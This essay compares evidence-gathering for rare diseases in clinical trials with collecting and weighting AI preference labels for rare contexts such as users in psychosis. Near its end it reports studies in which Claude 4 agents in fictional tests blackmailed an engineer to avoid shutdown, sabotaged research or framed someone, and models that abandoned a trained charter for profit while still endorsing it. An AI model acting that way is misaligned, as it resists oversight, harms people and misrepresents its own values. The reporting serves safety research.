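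Real recruitment can go much worse. *Direct-to-Consumer Recruitment Methods via Traditional and Social Media* (Applequist, Burroughs and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-month campaign for six studies of rare diseases. The campaign brought 1,465 referrals to the study websites. Of these, 136 people passed a first screening and left their contact details, and three enrolled.

### What trials of rare diseases look like

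*A comparison of interventional clinical trials in rare versus non-rare diseases* (Bell and Tudur Smith, 2014) analysed 24,088 trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In a single-arm trial, every patient gets the same treatment, so the trial has no comparison group of its own. In an open-label trial, patients and researchers know which treatment each patient gets, which can influence how they report the results.

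| | Rare diseases | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 2,759 | 21,329 |
| Median number of participants | 29 | 62 |
| Single-arm | 63.0% | 29.6% |
| Not randomised | 64.5% | 28.4% |
| Open-label | 78.7% | 52.2% |
| Terminated early | 13.7% | 6.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives 36.1% for non-randomised trials of other diseases, but that is the difference between the two groups.)

A trial with 29 participants in two equal arms would have only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 50%. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the table, though. Early-phase trials, which are often small and single-arm in any field, made up 72.5% of the rare-disease trials and 38.5% of the others.

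Most rare diseases had no trial in this sample. The 2,759 trials covered 430 of the 4,516 rare-disease terms that Bell and Tudur Smith identified. The count may understate coverage, because they left out trials that listed both rare and common conditions.

Applequist and colleagues cite a later analysis of 659 rare-disease trials inconsistently. They write that 199 of the trials (30.2%) closed for lack of patients, but then give the number as 64 of 659, or 32.1%. That percentage is also wrong, since 64 is 9.7% of 659.

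The original source, *Noncompletion and nonpublication of trials studying rare diseases* (Rees, Pica and colleagues, 2019), reports that 199 trials were discontinued for all reasons combined. A lack of patients stopped 64 of them according to the abstract and 62 according to the results table. By either count, about one in ten of all the trials studied closed for lack of patients, rather than three in ten.

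Some of the other trials that closed early produced useful evidence. The results table lists 45 that stopped because of what researchers had learned, such as a safety problem or a clear early result. These trials included more than half of all patients in discontinued trials.

Another 142 trials finished but were still unpublished four years later, so non-publication affected more than twice as many trials as a lack of patients did. Industry-funded trials were much less likely to close for lack of patients, which suggests that money and organisation matter too, although companies may choose diseases that are easier to recruit for.

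### The LEAP cohort

Eligibility rules can exclude many patients even when researchers are running trials of related diseases. Dyball, Madenidou and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Clinical trial eligibility of a real-world connective tissue disease cohort*, using the LEAP cohort of 391 patients from five UK hospital departments. Each patient had a connective tissue disease, an autoimmune condition such as lupus.

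The team reviewed 42 phase III trials, the large late-stage trials that companies usually run before seeking approval. Of these, 38 required patients to meet formal classification criteria, which are checklists of symptoms and test results. A specialist's diagnosis was not enough. The team then applied the most commonly used criteria to the cohort and found that 204 patients (52%) would be ineligible:

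- 91 had a diagnosis for which there were no phase III trials.
- 89 did not meet the criteria for the disease their specialist had diagnosed.
- 24 met those criteria but also met the criteria for a second connective tissue disease.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 164 | 79% |
| Sjögren's syndrome | 77 | 47% |
| Undifferentiated connective tissue disease | 61 | 0% |
| Systemic sclerosis | 37 | 41% |
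| Mixed connective tissue disease | 30 | 0% |
| Myositis | 22 | 27% |

Patients with lupus made up 42% of the cohort but 70% of those eligible, so the eligibility rules increased the share of the most common diagnosis. Filters on feedback data can increase the share of common contexts in the same way.

The 52% covers only diagnosis and classification. Trials also exclude people for taking certain medicines, having other illnesses or having a disease that is too mild or too severe. When the same research group included such rules in an earlier study of lupus, about two-thirds of patients were ineligible. But some trials accepted patients with overlapping diseases, so some of the 24 would be eligible for at least some trials.

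Of the 37 systemic sclerosis patients, 19 met the older criteria for their disease and 32 met the newer ones. But the total number of ineligible patients fell only from 204 to 197, because patients whose disease had no trial remained ineligible.

### Patients who fit no category, or two

Mixed connective tissue disease combines features of several related diseases. Of the 30 patients with this diagnosis, 17 met the older criteria for at least one other disease, and five of those 17 met the criteria for more than one. Across the whole cohort, 148 patients met no set of criteria, 212 met exactly one and 31 met two.

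Feedback data can contain similar cases. A message about neighbours who are listening could belong under noise complaints, disputes or mental health. If a developer requires annotators to choose one category and drops any message they disagree on, this one may be lost even though each annotator chose reasonably.

Putting every case into the nearest category is also risky. Of the 212 patients who met exactly one set of criteria, 25 met the criteria for a disease other than the one their specialist had diagnosed. Some could have joined a trial for that other disease, and their results would have counted as evidence about it.

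Strict criteria can make a trial far cheaper and its result clearer. Suppose the drug from the earlier example raises the share of patients who improve from 30% to 50% in one form of a disease but does nothing in another. If half of the participants have each form, only 40% of those who take the drug improve, and the trial needs 706 patients. Excluding the second group reduces that number to 182. But if researchers exclude that group before anyone has tested the drug on it, they don't know whether the drug would have worked.

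### How medicine fills the gap

One source of evidence is a patient registry, which collects data on people with a disease whether or not they join a trial. Rath and colleagues count 690 disease registries in Europe, covering 984 rare diseases, although many of the registries are limited in quality and scope.

*Strategies for eliciting and synthesizing evidence for guidelines in rare diseases* (Pai, Yeung and colleagues, 2019) describes how an expert panel used a registry of just over 500 patients with catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome. This disorder causes blood clots in several organs at once and kills about half of those who develop it. The panel wanted to know whether the drug rituximab helps, but only one of its experts had ever used it, so researchers compared deaths among registry patients who had received the drug and those who had not.

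The panel rated the result as very low certainty. The data lacked important variables, so the researchers could not adjust for other differences between the two groups. The same patient could also appear in both the registry and a published report and be counted twice. The panel still had more evidence than one expert's experience could provide.

Researchers can also get more information from each patient. In a crossover trial, everyone receives both treatments, one after the other, so differences between patients matter less. This works best for stable conditions and treatments with short-term effects. A preference pair already has a similar advantage, because both answers respond to the same prompt.

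Basket trials test one treatment on several diseases that share a biological mechanism. Dyball and colleagues recommend them for connective tissue diseases and say that, to their knowledge, mixed connective tissue disease has been included only in basket trials. Analysts can also use partial pooling, which draws on data from related groups to estimate the effect in each one. Both methods depend on the groups responding similarly, and a few patients per disease may not be enough to check this.

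Medical experts also extrapolate, but they are expected to justify it. Researchers gathering evidence for a guideline on how to organise care for haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, found little direct evidence and turned to studies of heart failure, chronic lung disease, asthma and diabetes, which are also long-term conditions that require several kinds of specialist.

Before the panel saw the combined results, its members had to judge whether each body of evidence was "sufficiently direct" to apply to haemophilia. This made it harder for them to accept a comparison just because they liked its conclusion. The researchers then recorded these judgements alongside the evidence, so readers could see which conclusions relied on evidence from other diseases.

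### Regulators' rules for very small populations

In Europe, the main guidance on small trials is still the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Clinical Trials in Small Populations* (2006). The agency's page *Clinical trials in small populations* lists the first version as current. Treatments for rare diseases must meet the same standards as others, although assessors take the difficulty of recruiting patients into account. Companies that depart from the usual methods must plan and justify this in advance.

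The guideline considers three situations. In the first, a randomised trial is possible but its results will be less clear than usual. In the second, a randomised trial would be much too small to be reliable, though it may still be better than an uncontrolled study. In the third, only case series or individual reports are available, and the company will need to collect more data after approval.

EMA ranks these kinds of evidence by strength, but its guideline says of all forms of evidence, including anecdotal reports, that "none should be ignored". In feedback data, a minimum-sample threshold does the opposite when it deletes the few examples of a rare situation.

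The European Medicines Agency's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists papers in preparation on small populations and on Bayesian methods, which can combine new data with earlier evidence. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) says that Europe lacks specific guidance on external controls, which are comparison patients from outside the trial. The agency expects to adopt such guidance by mid-2027. It published a guideline on extrapolation for children's medicines in 2024.

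The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a special process for very small populations on September 3, 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Under the FDA's *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*, one adequate and well-controlled study, possibly with a single arm, can be enough when combined with strong supporting evidence, such as evidence that the drug acts directly on the cause of the disease.

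To qualify, a treatment must meet all of these conditions:

- The disease generally affects fewer than 1,000 people in the United States.
- A known genetic defect present from birth is its main cause, and the treatment corrects that defect or replaces the missing protein.
- Patients deteriorate quickly towards serious disability or death.
- No adequate alternative treatment changes the course of the disease.

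A disease affecting one person in 100,000 would have about 3,400 patients in the United States, so it would usually be too common to qualify. Unlike a minimum-sample threshold, which removes groups that fall below it, the limit of 1,000 gives such groups access to a different kind of evidence. But most patients with an undifferentiated connective tissue disease would not qualify, however few they were, because their disease has no single known genetic cause.

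The process may change little in practice. BioSpace's *‘All Wrapper, No Gift’* quotes Paul Kim, an adviser to the National Organization for Rare Disorders, who thinks it restates what the FDA already does. The legal standard for approval also remains the same.

In February 2026, the FDA proposed a framework for treatments tailored to individual patients. Companies would have to identify a specific biological abnormality, show its connection to the disease and target it directly, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is a non-binding draft.

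In October, the FDA also launched an initiative to rethink drug development for rare diseases as a whole (FDA, 2026) and announced guidance for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease, as Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*. How far to relax the usual trial standards is still disputed. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* describes public comments to the FDA that supported flexibility, and a few asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials.

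### How closely feedback data resemble trials

Strict eligibility rules can reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs from 706 to 182, and an agreement cutoff can make the remaining feedback labels more consistent. Both rules can improve the average estimate while leaving no evidence about the people or contexts they exclude.

Unlike excluding patients from a trial, which does not change the drug, removing a context from the preference pairs can change the assistant.

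Gaps in medical evidence are also easier to see than gaps in feedback data. A specialist treating mixed connective tissue disease can find out that it has no phase III trials and no licensed treatment that changes its course, and then choose a treatment developed for a related disease, knowing that this is an extrapolation. An assistant can extrapolate to situations missing from its feedback data without anyone having decided that it should.

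Researchers usually report how many people they screened and excluded from a trial, and registries publish the eligibility rules. Some papers on preference data also record exclusions. NVIDIA's team reported overall exclusions for HelpSteer2-Preference, and Jin and colleagues gave the reasons for theirs. Anugraha and colleagues broke exclusions down by data source, and Zhou and Li by broad subject. None of this is detailed enough to show how many examples the filters removed from a rare context, such as conversations with people in psychosis.

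Trial records have a similar limit, since they don't count patients who never reached screening. Dyball and colleagues could estimate the full effect of the eligibility rules because they had a cohort of patients who were not selected by those rules. A random sample of prompts, taken before any filtering, could similarly let a developer estimate the full effect of the filtering.

The haemophilia panel's method could also work for feedback data. Before testing a reward model, a developer could ask clinicians whether preferences from everyday conversations should apply to a person in psychosis. The clinicians might accept a preference for clear language but reject a preference for agreement.

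Developers can commission labels for rare situations, which gives them a major advantage over medical researchers. If a disease has 50 patients in the EU, a trial there cannot enrol more than 50, whatever its budget. But a developer can write 182 conversations with a person in psychosis and collect five judgements on each. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, this would cost at least $910, and considerably more with clinicians as judges.

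These labels would be weaker evidence than a trial of the same size, because a trial measures whether patients improve and a label records only which answer a judge prefers.

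## Collecting and weighting labels for rare situations

In 2025 OpenAI brought in clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in mental-health crises. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In February 2026, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share of users was still the same, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs.

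OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and should not respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal answers, rating or analysing the answers of different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and changed the product, for example by moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

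### What the 2025 results show

OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of the default model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The table shows how often an automated grader found the answer acceptable.

| Area | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50% | 97% |
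| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |

OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests therefore do not represent ordinary traffic, and the low starting scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the cases.

Other measures show smaller improvements. On the mental-health test, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. OpenAI estimates that this share fell by 65% in recent traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

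OpenAI does not say that a minimum-sample threshold or any other filter had removed such cases from its earlier training data. The results are good evidence that a developer can improve behaviour in a rare context by working on it directly, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, they don't show how much the clinicians' labels contributed.

The clinicians agreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If these figures describe pairs of clinicians, they imply how often three would all agree. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so:

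pairwise agreement = share unanimous + (1 − share unanimous) / 3

Three clinicians would then be unanimous in about 57% to 66% of cases, so requiring unanimity would discard more than a third of these expensive judgements.

### Follow-up work in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Like the second feature in the earlier worked example, the notes give ChatGPT a stronger signal of its context.

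Together with new training, the notes raised the rate of safe answers in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open test made with more than 80 licensed experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, so this one covers a wider range of mental-health conversations.

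Independent evidence also points to improvement. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The study does not trace the gains to particular training data. But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help.

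### Oversampling a named context

Oversampling gives a context a larger share of the training data than it has in actual use. The developer identifies the context, finds or commissions prompts for it, collects labels and decides how much of the data those labels should make up.

Finding real prompts is a large part of the work. At a frequency of 0.01%, a developer would have to read about four million random messages to find 400. A classifier that found all 400 and wrongly selected one in a thousand of the other messages would leave about 4,400 to read. Real classifiers will miss some cases, and OpenAI notes that it must accept false alarms to detect a useful share of cases.

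Developers can also oversample by copying examples they already have, which costs less than collecting new ones but adds weight without adding information. If a developer copies four labels a hundred times each, they count as 400 in the training average. But the standard error of the estimated preference rate is still about 0.25, whereas 400 independent labels would reduce it to about 0.025. If one of the four labels is wrong, training also repeats that mistake a hundred times.

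Oversampling can affect common contexts too. In the earlier worked example, a reward model that could not recognise a crisis lost its preference in ordinary chats once crises made up half of the data. After OpenAI's October update, accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, but no evidence connects this fall to the mental-health training.

### Letting a model choose what people label

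In active learning, a model trained on the labels collected so far selects the examples people should label next, often those for which its predictions are least certain. The developer adds the new labels, retrains the model and repeats this until the labeling budget is spent.

Choosing which conversations to label by the model's uncertainty can fail in a rare context, because a model can be wrong without being unsure. In the worked example, the reward model gave the agreeing reply an 88% chance of winning in a crisis, when the right figure was 12%. A rule that selects predictions close to 50% would miss that conversation.

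Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this problem in a classifier trained to find hate speech against religious groups. Such hate speech made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. They started with 50 examples of it and 50 other comments. In one version, all 50 examples targeted Muslims, so the classifier had to find hate speech against Jews, Christians and five other groups without any starting examples. Each selection method then chose 100 comments per round for labelling.

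The least-confidence method picks the comments the classifier is least sure about. A classifier trained this way found 2% of the test comments aimed at the missing groups, fewer than one trained on randomly chosen comments. Discriminative active learning did best, at 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments least like those already labelled. Its overall score was not significantly different from the highest, so a developer who looked only at overall scores could easily have missed how much the methods differed on comments aimed at the missing groups.

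With every method, more than four in five of the comments the classifier flagged were false alarms. The difficulty also depends on the task. When Silcock and Löwe started with world news and left out sport, almost every method found the missing sports articles.

Starting examples usually come from a keyword search, which can be biased in unexpected ways. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception with the term "birth control", which mostly finds Catholic perspectives even though it seems precise. Similarly, a developer who searched for messages about neighbours listening would find some people with paranoid beliefs but miss a person in a manic state who is about to spend their savings.

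*Tail first sampling* is a more direct approach from image classification. In *Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025), a model guesses the category of each unlabelled image, and people then label the images it assigns to the rarest categories, starting with those it is least certain about. The guesses can be wrong, but the paper suggests that such images may still be useful to label because they are hard for the model.

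### Active learning on preference data

Results on preference data are mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answer each prompt, and a reward model estimates the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule picks two answers for a language model to judge, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch.

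The table shows how much the resulting data improved an assistant and a separate reward model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Pair chosen for labelling | Assistant's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| A large likely difference in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |

The uncertainty rule produced a worse assistant than random choice. It produced a slightly better reward model, but Melikidze and colleagues attribute differences that small to chance. With DRTS, one of their own methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better assistant than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset without active selection.

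These methods choose answers for a fixed set of prompts, so a context missing from the prompt collection stays missing. The researchers leave the choice of prompts to future work. Pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality may also be less useful in a crisis, where a harmful answer can look much like a good one.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that selects the prompts on which the assistant's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. On general data about helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, the rule gave no consistent gain over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes keep one small model's training from collapsing.

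The team tested only one selection rule on models of up to seven billion parameters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), however, reports consistent improvements over earlier selection methods. None of these three papers reports its main results separately for rare contexts, so the experiment on hate speech is more relevant, even though it did not use preference data.

### Writing synthetic cases

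Developers can also have people or models write examples of rare situations instead of searching millions of messages for them. Clinicians might describe several kinds of crisis, and a language model could write conversations based on each description. The clinicians could then remove the unrealistic conversations and compare different answers to each of the others.

The cases still need to resemble real ones. A model may write a textbook case of psychosis, with a clear delusion in the opening message, while a real person might first ask how to find a hidden microphone. Transluce used anonymised information about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. Many of these users were designed as difficult cases, and more than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviour to measure. Transluce created them for testing, but a developer could prepare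 training cases in the same way.

A fixed list of categories limits the examples a generator produces. *SpecAlign* (2026) raises this objection to safety datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, whose categories may not anticipate new attacks. Its method generates data from a written specification that can change and includes adversarial cases.

Some methods create extra judgements about existing situations rather than creating new situations. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) started with 3,000 labelled pairs of answers to medical questions. For each pair, a model wrote several judgements with reasons, without seeing the label. The method treats judgements that match the label as good and the others as bad, then pairs every good one with every bad one. If two of five judgements match, one label produces six training pairs.

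The resulting model chose the labelled answer in 83% of test cases, against 68% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same number of pairs. GPT-4o reached 81%. With 500 test cases, the two-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance, but the 15-point gain over the ordinary reward model is much too large to be.

This method is less promising where a model is usually wrong. If its judgements match a correct label only 12% of the time, as in the worked example of a crisis, there is a 53% chance (0.88^5) that none of five judgements matches. The method then has no good judgement to pair with the bad ones, so the label produces no training pairs. If the label is wrong, it can produce six misleading pairs. Also, 3,000 labels is far more than a rare context would normally have.

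### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, while group DRO minimises the error of the group with the highest one:

minimise, over all possible models, the largest value of: sum of (w_g × average error in group g)

The weights w_g cannot be negative and add up to 1, so the weighted error is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest error. In practice the weights usually change gradually. A common rule multiplies each weight by e^(η × error), where η sets the speed of change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These weights depend on the model's current error on each group, whereas inverse-propensity weights depend on an example's chance of entering the data.

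The table shows how this can affect the reward model's usual training error in the worked example when crises make up 1% of the data.

| Training | Error in ordinary chats | Error in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, model cannot recognise a crisis | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| Group DRO, model cannot recognise a crisis | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either method, model can recognise a crisis | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If the model can't tell the contexts apart, group DRO reduces the worst error by making the model favor neither option in both contexts. If the model can tell them apart, ordinary training would eventually reach the same result as group DRO, so group DRO can help mainly by making the model learn the difference before training stops.

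Group DRO can also concentrate on the wrong group. If people are evenly split about which of two poems is better, no model can reduce the average error on poems below 0.69. The method will keep giving weight to poems, even if the error in a crisis is 0.60 and better training could reduce it to 0.37. A very small group can instead get too little weight. If it has only four labels, a large model can memorise them, which reduces the group's training error and therefore its weight, even though the model's answers to new messages remain poor.

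*Group robust preference optimization* applies the idea to preference pairs. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), the method gives more weight to groups with a history of high error and adjusts for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods, reports that a version for DPO narrowed the gap in error between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. This result is encouraging, but it does not cover rare situations. A gap can also narrow partly because the best-served group gets worse results.

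The method also depends on how the developer draws the groups. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO treats the mix of cases within each group as fixed. If a "mental health" group consists mostly of questions about exam stress, its average error can be low while the answers to people in psychosis are terrible. *TPO* therefore also allows for changes in the prompts and preferences within a group.

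### Partial pooling instead of a hard minimum

Partial pooling gives a small group's data partial weight instead of either using them fully or ignoring them. It starts with an estimate from related contexts, called a prior, and relies on it less as labels from the rare context arrive.

Suppose related contexts give a prior equivalent to ten votes, eight for answer A and two for answer B. The rare context has four votes, of which one is for A. The pooled estimate adds them together:

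(8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 64%

The estimate is 80% if the developer uses only votes from the related contexts, and 25% if it uses only votes from the rare one. Pooling them gives a figure in between, which moves towards 25% as the rare context gets more votes. In the table, the share of the rare context's votes favouring A is assumed to stay at a quarter.

| Votes in the rare context | Estimate with a minimum of ten | Pooled estimate |
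|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 8 | 80% | 56% |
| 12 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 25% | 36% |
| 400 | 25% | 26% |

With pooling, each vote moves the estimate a little, whereas under a hard minimum of ten, the first nine votes have no effect until the tenth arrives. A developer can get an effect similar to pooling in a reward model by giving the rare context its own adjustment to the reward gap and adding a penalty that keeps this adjustment small unless the labels support a larger one.

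The prior's strength should depend on how much preference rates vary across related contexts. A prior of 8 to 2 is reasonable if the rates typically lie about 12 percentage points from their average of 80%. If nearly all of them lie within one or two points of that average, the prior should be much stronger.

A developer should not simply add up every vote from the related contexts. With a prior of 800 to 200, the four votes about the crisis would move the estimate only from 80% to 79.8%. A thousand votes about phone bills and recipes can measure precisely what people want in those contexts, but not how closely a crisis resembles them.

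In a related approach, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can learn from many people's preferences and then infer a new person's from a few examples. This could work well if the new person resembles some of those in the training data, but a developer cannot assume that resemblance in an unusual context.

### When the prior misleads

Pooling works badly when a context is rare because it differs from the others. Suppose reply A agrees with the user, and the true preference for it in a crisis is 12%. If the first four votes all go against A, the pooled estimate of that preference is still 8/14, or 57%.

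The estimate would fall below 50% after about eight typical votes with the prior of 8 to 2, but only after about 790 with the prior of 800 to 200. The weaker prior allows a faster correction because it counts as 10 votes rather than 1,000.

Even the weaker prior, 8 to 2, implies only a 2% chance that most people in a new context prefer B, under the standard statistical model behind this calculation. A developer who has reason to suspect that preferences might be reversed can include that possibility in the prior. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ordinary 8 to 2 prior applies and a 10% chance that the right prior is 2 to 8. If one of four votes is for A, the chance that the reversed prior applies rises to 45%, and the pooled estimate of support for A falls to 45% instead of 64%.

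Averaging can also hide important disagreement. An estimate of 45% could mean that judges are nearly evenly split or that the developer doesn't know which of two very different priors applies. Distributional reward models can represent a split among judges, but if the priors conflict, the developer needs more labels, or needs clinicians to judge which one applies.

### What the methods cost

Suppose a developer wants 400 labelled pairs from a context that makes up 0.01% of use. Lambert estimates that each human judgement costs a dollar or more. At that rate, labelling random prompts until they include 400 from this context would cost at least $4 million, although the other labels would have some value. Collecting five judgements on each of 400 targeted pairs would cost at least $2,000. If clinicians charge $10 per judgement, at the upper end of Lambert's estimate, the judgements would cost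 $20,000, plus the cost of finding or writing the prompts.

Any large developer can afford to label one rare context this way, but there are many, and labelling a thousand would cost $20 million. Language models could supply the same two million judgements for less than $20,000, but their judgements may be least reliable in these contexts. A sensible compromise is to use clinicians' labels where mistakes are dangerous and hard for users to notice, and cheap labels or extrapolation for contexts such as obscure phone tariffs.

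Group DRO and partial pooling cost less because they use labels the developer already has, but neither can replace missing evidence. If a group has no labels, group DRO has no error to measure for it, and partial pooling's estimate for it is just the prior.

### Noticing the context first

Each method also requires someone to have noticed the rare situation, at least in broad terms. A developer can't oversample a situation without a description of it, and someone writing a synthetic case has to imagine it. Group DRO and partial pooling, as described here, require the developer to know which examples belong together.

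Reading conversations is one way to notice new problems, but there are far too many for people to read them all. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

Frequency also influences which rare contexts get attention. OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental-health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but rarer emergencies may have to wait even when a company is deliberately working on rare cases.

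Discriminative active learning is a partial exception, because it helped the classifier find comments aimed at religious groups that nobody had identified. But it started with 50 examples of religious hate speech, so somebody had already decided to look for that kind of speech.

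## Written rules, uncertainty and referral where labels are missing

Developers cannot label every rare situation in advance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover the long tail of contexts in real use. For situations without labels, developers can still write down how a model should behave, make training more cautious where reward models' predictions are uncertain, or have the assistant pass the case on.

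### Training on written principles

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, but they can change its defaults, such as tone. For grey areas, the spec gives lists of considerations and short examples of good and bad answers.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one explains the reasons for them, because the company thinks a model needs to understand those reasons to use good judgement in new situations. It keeps fixed rules for a few dangerous cases, such as requests for help with a biological attack.

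Developers then have to turn such a text into training data or rewards. A model can draft an answer, compare it with the relevant passage and rewrite it, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. A model can also grade or rank answers against the text.

A third method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason from the rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the steps:

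1. Collect prompts and label each with a safety category, such as self-harm.
2. Give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy for that category, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Delete the policy, but keep the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Drop the examples that a reward model scores badly.
5. Train the final model on the rest, often followed by reinforcement learning.

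The final model should then be able to apply the policy without being given it. But this process can miss rare situations too. At step 2, a message that fits no category has no policy of its own, and at step 4, a reward model without labels from a context may discard good answers.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) avoids these steps by having the model reason over a short set of rules when it answers. The paper presents this as a way to adapt to changing rules without much retraining, though someone still has to write a rule that fits the situation.

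### Tests on situations missing from training

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its safety training. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to missing data. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, so when the models worked as agents, they reverted to behavior learned in pretraining.

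The team tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model made the unethical choice in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
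| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is the best test of transfer because its conversations have a user facing the dilemma and Claude only giving advice, whereas in the tests Claude has to act. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

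The team also tried selecting examples by their scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary training. This worked even worse than the plain examples that gave 15%, and the team believes the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether training transfers between subjects. A language model wrote conversations that each combined one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, with one of 12 fields, such as health or law. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with standard data in place of these conversations.

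The model still improved on health and mental-health tests when the team left out all the health and science conversations. When the team used only health conversations, the model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11 percentage points, and got significantly worse on one. However, the excluded fields were missing only from the added 5%, and the standard data may have covered them.

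The team then kept the same conversations but rewarded responses for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of for meeting the written criteria. Results did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while training with the written criteria had improved them on seven. Adding prompts from a neglected context may achieve little if the grader rewards the wrong behavior.

Other results are less encouraging. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs under a seven-clause charter. They trained models on documents about the whole charter, then on examples that demonstrated only five clauses. The models learned those five fully. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the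 documents described the two clauses without giving examples of dispatchers following them.

In a second experiment, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice in all 8,192 examples. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit lowered that figure to 13%, though the resulting model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

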